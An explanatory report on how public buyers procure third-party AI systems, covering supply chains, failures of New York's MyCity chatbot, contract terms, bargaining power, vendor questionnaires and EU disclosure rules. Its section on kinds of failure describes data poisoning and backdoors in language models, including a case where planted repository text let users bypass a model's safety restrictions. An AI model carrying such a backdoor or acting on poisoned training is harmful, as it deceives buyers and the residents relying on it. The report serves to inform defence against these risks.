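# Buying AI safely: how procurement, contracts and audit rights can shape third-party models

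## What a buyer of AI depends on

AI procurement is how an organisation chooses, contracts for and accepts an AI system that somebody else has built. The buyer may be a city, a hospital, a bank or a ministry. Few such buyers train their own models. They pay a supplier, which sells them a model or a product containing one, and the supplier often relies on a developer, which trained the model. Much of what makes the product safe or unsafe therefore happens where the buyer can't see it. Buyers have some influence over it through the products they choose, the contract terms they set, and the tests and inspections they carry out.

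An AI system's supply chain is the organisations, data, code, models and services that together produce it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) traces early chains back decades, to the outsourcing of data labelling. They grew quickly once general-purpose models, which one company trains and many others adapt, made AI affordable to adopt. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 organisations in public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, a count that misses private deals.

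### One purchase, followed back

In September 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city had planned to build MyCity with its own staff but had too few. By October 2025 it had spent more than $100 million on all of MyCity, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, according to the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's chief auditor. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, told the City Council that the chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI technology.

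Fifty vendors are hard to draw. A plainer purchase of the same kind, in which a city buys a benefits chatbot from a single company, might involve these parties:

| Party | What it contributes | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Asks questions and acts on the answers | Nobody in the chain |
| City (the buyer) | Money, benefit rules, documents | Integrator |
| Integrator (the supplier) | Adapts a model to the task and connects it to the city's documents | City, cloud host |
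| Cloud host | Runs the model on its own machines | Integrator, developer |
| Developer | Trains the model | Cloud host, data suppliers |
| Data supplier | Provides training examples and expert labour | Developer, its own workers |

The city has one contract. The rest of the supply chain depends on agreements between other companies, whose terms the city may never see. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that an AI provider in a US federal purchase may have no contract with the government, and may not even know that it is supporting a government contract.

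Real supply chains don't always match the table. A cloud host may also train models, and a developer may sell directly to the buyer. In June 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, defined four roles in a draft contract clause. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists them as the developer, the operator that hosts the model, the integrator that configures it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 without those definitions. It bases duties on the work instead, so they apply to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors a language model handling government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

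Information about risks often fails to pass along such a chain. A developer knows its model's limitations but not what the city will use it for, and the city is in the opposite position. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the user may never hear of a risk: companies keep what they know confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only once the parts operate together. Information about data suppliers is especially hard to find. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) searched the public documentation of 26 code-writing models from ten publishers, including each model's main description and the references in it. On each of five social topics, among them fair wages and working conditions, it found no evidence for between 58 and 85 per cent of the models. Anyone could download these models,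 so their publishers were already more open than many.

### How training produces behaviour

A language model turns text into numbers and runs a very large calculation on them using its model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. The calculation produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

To train a model, the developer first collects text, removes duplicates and filters out some harmful material. In pre-training, software gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more probable. It repeats this across an immense body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue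 text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and scores that reward some outputs and penalise others.

Besides the model's weights, the city buys the parts an integrator adds: written instructions, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and often a search function that fetches official documents. The model and these parts together make up the AI system.

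A reviewer can check much of the software around a language model by reading its code, but cannot check the model's own behaviour that way. New York, for example, has a law against refusing cash. In a conventional program, that rule would be a line of code that a reviewer could find, check and correct. In a language model, whatever makes it answer rightly or wrongly about cash is spread across an enormous number of unlabelled weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that this matters for security because a tool can flag an altered line of code, but a harmful training example leaves no obvious mark in the finished model. Researchers can examine weights for suspicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne consider those methods significantly underdeveloped, and a buyer who uses the model only through a cloud host has no access to the weights.

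Some buyers do have the model's weights, because they use an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. The GSA clause distinguishes this from a "Fully Open Model", whose architecture, code and datasets are also public. The distinction matters to a buyer because the weights alone give no record of how the developer produced them.

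### Four kinds of failure

An AI system can behave unsafely or unreliably without being attacked. When journalists tested the MyCity chatbot in 2024, its answers suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, as The Markup (2026) recounts in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. When the Comptroller's auditors later asked it about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The city's technology office said that accuracy was consistently above 95 per cent. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the wrong total, and that accuracy as a share of questions asked was between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. The fault could lie in the model, the documents supplied to it or the instructions around it, and neither figure shows which.

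In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately plants harmful examples in material that a developer will later use for training. The result may be a worse model, a slanted one, or one with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger or condition is present. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. A few hundred planted documents may be enough for such an attack. A buyer's tests can easily miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a more serious scenario, still hypothetical, in which a model used inside a government works for a hostile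 state.

A model may also be sound when it leaves the developer but altered by the time it reaches the buyer. Somebody may change the weights, serve a different model under the same name, or corrupt a software component the system relies on. The last of these happened in March 2026, when attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to many different models, apparently after an earlier compromise of the security tool Trivy. Schaumann (2026) writes in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to trigger the theft. The public package index quarantined LiteLLM within hours.

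Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was compromised during those hours. It confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. An incident record kept by the OECD (2026), *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, puts the number of affected firms in the thousands. The reported harm at Mercor was exposed data, not altered weights. Even so, a city using a chatbot built on one of those developers' models would have had no contract with Mercor and little reason to know that LiteLLM was in the supply chain.

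The remaining kind of failure is an unannounced change to a hosted model, which somebody else runs and the buyer sends requests to. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the best measurement. Researchers sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models at ten providers for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the model has changed. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, or about 15 per cent. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, but a buyer who uses one through a host gets whatever the host decides to run. The changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked about some of them, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius said that it makes changes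 regularly.

Developers do announce some changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares model replacements, for which providers publish dates, with changes to how a provider serves the same model, for which they do not. The model's name can stay the same after these unannounced changes, so a city that tested its chatbot in March may be running something different in June and be unable to tell from the answers.

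### Four instruments, and how they might reach the developer

A buyer has four tools. Selection means choosing among suppliers and models, or choosing to buy nothing. Contract terms are duties the supplier accepts in return for payment, with remedies if it fails to meet them. Testing means running the system on cases that matter to the buyer, before and after purchase. Audit means inspecting the supplier's records, systems or practices, directly or through an independent auditor. A buyer can select on its own authority and test the system as far as its access allows, but it needs the supplier's agreement, or a law, for contract terms and audits.

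Procurement, contracts and audit rights can all protect the buyer without changing what the developer does. A city that rejects a bad chatbot is better off even if the underlying model stays the same. Changing the developer's practice requires something more.

The simplest pressure a buyer can put on a supplier is to stop buying. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the LiteLLM attack. Meta was a large customer dealing directly with the company at fault. When a city cancels a chatbot it bought through an integrator, the integrator loses the business, and the model's developer may lose too little to notice or never learn the reason. Buyers can also use this pressure to push for less caution, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

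A contractual duty can reach beyond the buyer's direct supplier if each company passes it on. A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The final GSA clause works this way, and contractors must demonstrate compliance through such clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks. The duty stops at the first company that refuses to sign. A small integrator may have to accept a developer's standard terms. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that OpenAI's terms let the company update its services and let the customer terminate if functionality falls materially. The right to terminate is of limited use to a buyer who has built a public service on the model.

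Testing and audit can also expose faults to people outside the contract. In New York, journalists first exposed the chatbot's faults. The city defended the chatbot at first, then added disclaimers and improved some answers. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named it as a way to save money. According to The Markup, his spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting. The chatbot was gone by 4 February. Exposure clearly helped to change the buyer's mind, nearly two years after the first tests. To change a developer's practice, it would also have to show that the fault lay in the model and reach someone at the developer with a reason to fix it.

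Finally, terms won by one customer may spread to others. Once a developer has set up a process for warning a large buyer about model changes, it can warn everyone else with little extra work. Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, urges private buyers to copy the structure of the GSA clause, which pairs notice of a model change with access to the replacement and a chance to test it. This is one commentator's advice, so it is weak evidence that contracts elsewhere are changing. Concessions to developers can spread too. In June, after industry objected to its first draft, GSA added an express statement that contractors need not disclose model weights or trade secrets. Private buyers who copy the revised draft may adopt this exemption as well.

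## Judging how much bargaining power a buyer has

Before deciding what to demand, a buyer needs a rough idea of what the supplier would lose by refusing. That depends mainly on the buyer's share of the supplier's revenue, the number of acceptable alternatives, the cost of switching, and whether other buyers want the same term. A buyer can rarely measure any of these exactly, but a crude estimate is often enough to tell which demands are realistic.

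A buyer that goes through an integrator needs to estimate its bargaining power with the integrator and the developer separately. A small integrator whose largest customer is a city might agree to almost anything the city asks, but then be unable to deliver the parts that depend on the model.

### When compliance pays

The figures in this example are invented. Several buyers want a developer to warn them before it changes a model and to keep the old version running while they test the new one. Setting this up would cost the developer $3 million. Each buyer has a $1 million contract with a 40 per cent margin, so the developer keeps $400,000 after paying to serve that buyer.

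If seven buyers would leave over a refusal, the developer would lose $2.8 million in margin, which is less than the safeguard would cost. An eighth would raise the loss to $3.2 million, making it cheaper to comply. In general, if the safeguard costs C, each contract is worth V and the margin is m, the developer does better to comply once the number of insistent buyers, n, satisfies n × m × V > C.

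Small changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example (invented figures) | Net amount at stake per buyer | Buyers needed to cover $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 8 |
| Each contract runs for three years at $1 million a year | $1.2 million | 3 |
| The safeguard also costs $100,000 per contract to operate | $300,000 | 10 |
| Each buyer is only 50 per cent likely to leave if refused | $200,000 | 15 |
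| An integrator passes on only $200,000 of each contract | $80,000 | 38 |

If the safeguard cost more than $400,000 per contract to operate, buyers would have to offer a higher price, however many of them joined together. Buyers can therefore win a safeguard collectively much more easily when the developer pays for it once than when it pays again for every customer.

The example is simplified in other ways too. Some of the developer's other customers may dislike the safeguard, perhaps because it makes the product slower, and the risk of losing them is a reason not to add it. Others may find the product more attractive with it. The calculation leaves out residents who would suffer from a fault, since they have no contract to withhold. A buyer counts towards the eight only if it would really leave, because the developer loses no business if it refuses the term and the buyer signs anyway.

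### How small a $1 million contract is

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives a figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI. At those rates, a $1 million annual contract is about 0.001 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.002 per cent of OpenAI's.

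A buyer can also spend the same amount and still make up a smaller share of a vendor's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). If a customer spent the same amount in both quarters, its share of Anthropic's revenue fell to about a twelfth of what it had been.

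Some of Anthropic's customers have bargaining power. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Anthropic*, drawing on the company's prospectus, that the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 per cent. That is an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, averaging about $2.2 million. A city with a $1 million contract would be an ordinary customer in this second group. It would have little hope of changing Anthropic's practice by itself, and eight cities together would also have little hope if the change were expensive.

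A public buyer may have a better chance of getting a safeguard through a larger company. Sacra reports that the consulting firm PwC builds Claude, Anthropic's model, into its work for clients, and that Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its own employees. Both firms probably get more attention from Anthropic than a city does. If a state is an important client of such a firm, it could ask the firm to seek the safeguard for all its public clients. This is an inference from the firms' use of Claude, and neither is known to have made such a request.

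Even a very large buyer can ask for too much. The federal government buys more than any city, and the Pentagon has even more power over suppliers. Yet the law firm Baker Botts warned that the first draft of GSA's AI clause might drive away developers that earn only a small share of their revenue from federal sales. If the leading developers left, agencies would have to buy from less capable ones.

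### Alternatives and the cost of switching

An alternative strengthens the buyer's position only if it is good enough for the job and its supplier would accept the disputed term. For example, having five capable models to choose from doesn't help a buyer negotiate for notice of changes if all five developers refuse to give it.

Developers compete to supply models for ordinary business uses. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Open-weight models give buyers more choice, because a buyer can run one itself or pick among several hosts. These cases show that customers will switch for performance or commercial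 advantage, but not that any have switched to get a better safeguard.

In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, much of which it must pay for whether or not customers use it. Customers as a whole therefore have considerable power over the company. A single customer's power depends on whether Anthropic has spare capacity. If it does, losing a $1 million customer costs it nearly the whole $1 million, but if capacity is short, it can sell that customer's share to someone else and lose almost nothing.

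Kahn also describes how Anthropic has tried to move business customers onto non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in return for lower prices. A buyer may reasonably want the discount, but once it accepts, it can no longer threaten to leave, so it should settle any safeguards it cares about in the same negotiation.

Public bodies usually find it harder to leave a vendor than the cancellation terms suggest. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, explains how dependence builds up. Staff learn the vendor's system and forget the process underneath it. The data needed for a move may be hard to export, and the vendor may hold the rights to information about the system's performance. The more than 600 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) compiled in 2023 averaged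 seven years in length. To use invented figures again, suppose that moving would cost a city $600,000 and that it values a missing safeguard at $200,000. The city will stay, and an experienced supplier will know this.

Michigan's experience shows that a buyer can switch suppliers at great expense without using the bargaining power the switch briefly gives it. In 2013 the state signed a contract worth roughly $50 million for MiDAS, a system that handled unemployment claims and looked for fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The state replaced it in 2022 with a system from Deloitte, at a projected cost of $78 million over ten years. According to Kim and Kesari, neither contract had meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. The state probably had as good a chance to demand them as any buyer gets, because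 it was choosing a new supplier for a large contract after a public scandal.

### What public buyers actually obtain

Kim and Kesari also sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 state AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida by subject. They classed 77 per cent as boilerplate, such as clauses on events outside either party's control. Transparency provisions, including audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 per cent. Cybersecurity provisions made up 3.0 per cent, and fairness and accountability provisions, which cover bias testing and non-discrimination, made up 2.4 per cent.

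Those percentages amount to about 200 transparency provisions and 90 fairness provisions, or slightly less than one and slightly less than half of one per contract. It would be a mistake to read them as the share of contracts with such protections, since one contract might hold ten transparency provisions and nine others none. Nor is a high share of boilerplate bad in itself. Any contract needs a lot of routine text, and a single well-written audit right can be worth more than a page of vague promises. (The memo's summary mentions "thousands" of contracts, but the provisions came from the 215.)

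A signed contract doesn't record what the buyer asked for, which is the larger gap when judging bargaining power. The states may have requested bias testing and been refused, or they may never have raised it. Kim and Kesari lean towards the second explanation, writing that AI-specific considerations rarely enter the process and that agencies may not ask about bias testing or access to training data.

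Interviews give a better view of the negotiations. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology departments, and all had some part in buying or overseeing technology. The interviews gave evidence for both explanations. One team bought a chatbot without ever raising the risk of false answers with the vendor, while other employees made requests that vendors refused.

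These cities also acquired a great deal of AI without any negotiation. Most cities' rules let employees use a purchasing card for anything below a price threshold, on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk. That assumption works fairly well for office furniture, but a free AI tool can still receive confidential information about residents, as happened in one city when an employee used a free transcription service. One manager said that his department often had no idea what others had bought below the threshold. Free trials, donated software and purchases under another government's contract could also escape review, and suppliers sometimes added AI features to products already under contract.

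In all these cases the city typically accepts the supplier's standard terms without using whatever bargaining power it might have had. Some cities have partly closed this gap. One sends even donated products through its central purchasing review, and three had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free tools.

When employees did make requests, vendors often cited intellectual property and refused. They declined to report accuracy separately for different groups of people or to say whether they would use city data to train models. Some would not let cities opt out of new AI features. Several employees could not switch off AI features in business software that their cities depended on, and switching vendors would have meant replacing a whole office system to get rid of one assistant. One city did stop paying for Zoom, which was easier to give up, because it was uncomfortable with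 the AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues found that a reviewer's power inside the city mattered as much as the city's power over the vendor. Rebecca (a pseudonym) worked in a city whose policy required AI review before purchase. When a vendor told her that basic facts about its model's performance were proprietary, she turned the purchase down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A vendor that knows this can ignore the reviewer. Giving someone the authority to refuse a purchase costs a city very little and is probably the cheapest way to gain bargaining power.

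The study is limited because the researchers found their cities through personal contacts, their sample leaned towards large ones, and they did not interview vendors. Smaller cities probably have less power, since they have less money and fewer specialists. The interviews are also more than two years old, and some cities have organised since. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started in 2023, now has more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, and it doesn't allow vendors on its procurement committee.

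### Buying together

Eight cities buying separately may never discover that they want the same thing. Pooled purchasing, which US governments call cooperative purchasing, could solve this. One state, the lead state, invites bids and negotiates a master contract. Other states and local governments can then buy under it without running their own competition. The main US programme for states is ValuePoint, run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in the EPIC data came through it.

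Buyers have much more bargaining power when they negotiate together. In the invented example, one state with a $1 million contract puts $400,000 of the developer's margin at risk, which is too little to justify a $3 million safeguard. Twenty such states bargaining together put $8 million at risk, so the developer should agree to the safeguard.

But the states don't usually bargain together. The lead state negotiates and the others join later. Suppose the lead state leaves out the duty to warn of model changes, through haste or oversight, and the supplier signs. Over the next three years, nineteen more states join and accept the same text. Together they bring the supplier $19 million a year, but the supplier never has to choose between that money and the safeguard. A late member that wants the duty added must either negotiate alone, with its own $400,000 against the $3 million cost, or give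 up the convenience that made the contract attractive. In practice, the first contract therefore binds every later member, even where the rules would allow changes.

This account fits what Johnson and colleagues heard in the cities. Cities that "piggybacked" on another government's contract often did not renegotiate it, so any AI terms they had drafted for their own contracts did not apply. Kim and Kesari make the same point about states, where the lead state's boilerplate often becomes the template for everyone.

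The same mechanism spreads a strong first contract just as widely. To get one, prospective members would have to agree on their essential terms before the lead state invites bids. Ideally, they would also promise not to join a contract that lacks those terms. Without that promise, the lead state can only tell bidders that others might follow.

Buyers can also share terms without sharing a contract. The GovAI Coalition publishes standard questions and contract language that any agency may use. This helps buyers to want the same thing, which is one of the two conditions they need to meet in the worked example. But most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick the items that mattered most to them. That is sensible for each city, but a developer may then face eight cities with eight different lists, and no single demand with enough money behind it.

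### Whether public buying changes what everyone is sold

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that governments make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, usually without noticing. Whoever designs such a system must decide what it predicts, which data it learns from, how to balance false alarms against missed cases, and how officials will use the result. If an official made these decisions directly, administrative law would often require reasons, a record and some public involvement, because they affect how the government treats people. Purchasing rules focus on price, fair bidding and competition, so when an agency buys a finished system, the vendor makes the same decisions with none of those checks.

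Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will commit further crimes. Wisconsin used it in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this, and his case reached the state's supreme court. State law forbids judges to treat gender as a factor in sentencing, but no court managed to establish how the software used it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever considered the matter. They also cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development.

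This is good evidence that a purchase can set policy for the people subject to it. The argument needs some adjustment for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, because the city has no say in what data the developer used. The city can still decide which documents the chatbot relies on and when it should refuse to answer, and if the city doesn't, the integrator will. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policy, with expert analysis and public participation before the purchase.

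Some reformers also hope that public buyers who insist on better products will change what suppliers offer to everybody. Johnson and colleagues were doubtful, because vendors so often refused even basic requests. Evidence that public buying can change a private market has to come from outside AI, and a careful study of green building in California provides some.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features such as energy efficiency. These policies did not bind private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that adopted a policy with 180 similar cities that did not, using population and the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of how green the residents were.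 They compared how many private buildings developers registered for LEED certification in the two groups.

Cities with a policy had 2.1 more private registrations for each year the policy had been in force, a 30 per cent increase according to Simcoe and Toffel. The number of building professionals who had passed the LEED exam rose by 22 per cent. Neighbouring cities without a policy had 12 per cent more private registrations than their own matched controls. Developers were probably waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, while those professionals were waiting for enough work to justify learning it. A city's promise to build green probably gave the professionals a reason to start learning.

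The evidence is decent but limited. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the increase in private registrations was no longer statistically significant in the cities that had adopted a policy, though it was in the larger group of neighbours. The main estimate has also fallen. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier version, described private adoption as nearly twice as fast. Registrations also record intentions to certify buildings rather than energy saved, and an AI safety label could similarly spread without models becoming safer.

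Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending the result to markets where government buys only a small share, where the purchase brings private buyers few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. The first limit applies to AI. Governments accounted for about 26 per cent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. For state AI contracts, Kim and Kesari report that the ten largest vendors in the EPIC data had contracts worth up to about $715 million in total. Even if all of that went to Anthropic in a single year, it would be less than 1 per cent of the company's annualised revenue. The data are from 2023 and leave out federal and most local purchases, but the gap is very large. Construction is also a local business, so a mid-sized city can be an important customer, whereas the leading AI developers sell the same models around the world.

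How much other buyers benefit directly depends on the safeguard. Certified green buildings earned rents 3 to 5 per cent higher, so private developers had their own reason to seek certification. A bank or a hospital would want notice of model changes for its own protection, and might copy a city that had obtained it. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether a benefits chatbot treats tenants fairly. AI is also arguably at a better stage than most markets for a buyer to have influence, because its standards are still forming, as LEED's were in 2001.

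The Californian result probably carries over in part. Public buyers are too small a share of the market to change how frontier models are trained. They matter much more to integrators that specialise in government work, and to independent testers and auditors. Much like the Californian architects, testers and auditors need steady demand before they have reason to build up the skill. If many cities required an independent test before purchase, more firms would learn to carry one out, and private buyers could then hire the same firms.

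## Asking suppliers for information before buying

The easiest way for a buyer to use its bargaining power is to ask questions before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. The answers help the buyer compare products, plan its own tests and decide which promises to write into the contract. But suppliers have an incentive to make their products look good, and an integrator may know little about the model inside its product.

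### What to ask

A city buying the benefits chatbot described earlier would want to cover at least these subjects:

| Subject | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which tasks and users did you design it for, and which uses do you forbid? | A tool that is safe for trained staff may mislead residents |
| Underlying model | Which model does it use, in which exact version, and who hosts it? | The city can't act on a warning about a model it doesn't know it has |
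| Data sources | What did you train or adapt the model on, and which documents does it search? | Another state's benefit rules, or last year's, produce wrong answers |
| Test results | Which version did you test, on what questions, and who marked the answers? | A score means little without its conditions |
| Known failures | Where does it go wrong, and what have other customers reported? | The city learns where to test first |
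| Subcontractors | Which other companies help to run it or receive our data? | A breach can begin at a company the city has never heard of |
| Changes | What can change after we buy, and how will you tell us? | Old test results may not apply to a new version |

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, code and licences, can provide some of the same information. The city should also accept "we don't know" as an answer, as long as the supplier says who does. Otherwise, an integrator that has never seen the developer's training data may guess.

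An answer is checkable if it gives the buyer a way to find out whether it is false. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the supplier of an office chatbot that claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests". The city could not have disproved this with a test of its own, because the supplier gave no figure or set of questions. Another office chatbot's supplier was more candid, reporting precision of 79.5 per cent against a target of 90, but the city still couldn't repeat the test. A checkable answer (this one is invented) might read: "Version 4.2 answered 352 of 400 questions correctly, or 88 per cent. We took the questions from one county's call records for March, and two benefits officers marked the answers. We attach all 400." The city could rerun the questions, read the 48 wrong answers and judge whether its own residents ask similar questions.

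Answers about product changes show the same contrast. One supplier in the study wrote only that it updated its system "frequently". A checkable answer, again invented, would give the dated release of the model in use, commit the supplier to 30 days' notice before any replacement, and attach the last three notices sent to customers. The city could ring another customer to check whether those notices arrived, but it still couldn't rule out an unannounced change by the cloud host.

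### What suppliers wrote when cities asked

The GovAI Coalition's standard questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and governance. Hundreds of suppliers have used it, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets. Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what those suppliers wrote and why.

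The researchers collected 39 sheets completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the sheets from 1 to 3 on four subjects, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets receiving the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score and ten the middle one. One supplier wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even answers with the middle score left out information a buyer would need. The maker of a tool for reviewing permit applications said it had trained the tool on past municipal project files, but didn't say which municipalities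 they came from.

The answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one sheets reported no results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. No sheet received the top score for its performance answers, and none reported a test on a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products. When invited to describe their responsible AI policies, many suppliers left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

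The interviews help to explain the gaps. The registry is searchable, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. The head of a one-person company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. One supplier answered the performance question by claiming a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time staff spent writing reports. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Some buyers encouraged this focus on benefits. A finance specialist in a small city said they did not want to get technical and cared about how the product solved the problem.

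Suppliers also feared that competitors would read their answers. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Other suppliers could not answer because they had built their products on somebody else's model and had no access to its training data. Several people suggested standard entries for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This seems sensible, because the developer's part of the answer would be the same on every sheet and the integrator could focus on what it had added.

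The coalition's review gave suppliers little reason to do better, because it focused far more on whether a sheet was complete than on whether it was accurate or technically sound.

Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless argue that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. One supplier wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". A city could reply by describing its own case and asking for results on it. Another said that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a city could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. A privacy specialist in one city recalled a supplier that had given honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The city and the supplier then worked together to improve the system. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products on FactSheets alone, and that cities combine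 them with pilots, tests or independent audits.

The scores are good evidence that a voluntary, public form produces little information about data and performance. The evidence that the form leads to better conversations is weaker. It comes from interviews with people who had mostly chosen to join the coalition, where the researchers themselves volunteered, and nobody compared the cities that followed up to those that didn't. The buyer also needs someone who can judge the supplier's replies, and both suppliers and agencies acknowledged that this expertise is often missing. The conversation probably goes better when that person can also refuse the purchase.

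Suppliers might be less reluctant if buyers stopped asking for everything in one public document. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests choosing the channel according to how sensitive the information is. A supplier would publish a product's purpose and main functions, share test results and methods in confidence with the buyer, and show its most sensitive records, such as those on security weaknesses, only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Public buyers are less able than private ones to keep information confidential, because a promise of confidentiality can't override a public-records law. But they can tell suppliers beforehand which answers the law lets a buyer withhold from the public.

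### What EU law obliges suppliers to disclose

The EU AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots, to give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The documentation must enable that company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, size and licence, along with the type and origin of the training data. The minimum list does not include test scores.

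In the benefits chatbot's supply chain, the developer would owe this documentation to the integrator. The city would have no direct claim to it and would have to ask the integrator to share what it could. But the city can read the summary of training content that Article 53 requires developers to publish. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, must still publish this summary. They do not have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

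Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has been able to fine model developers only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), so there has been little time to see how strictly it will enforce Article 53.

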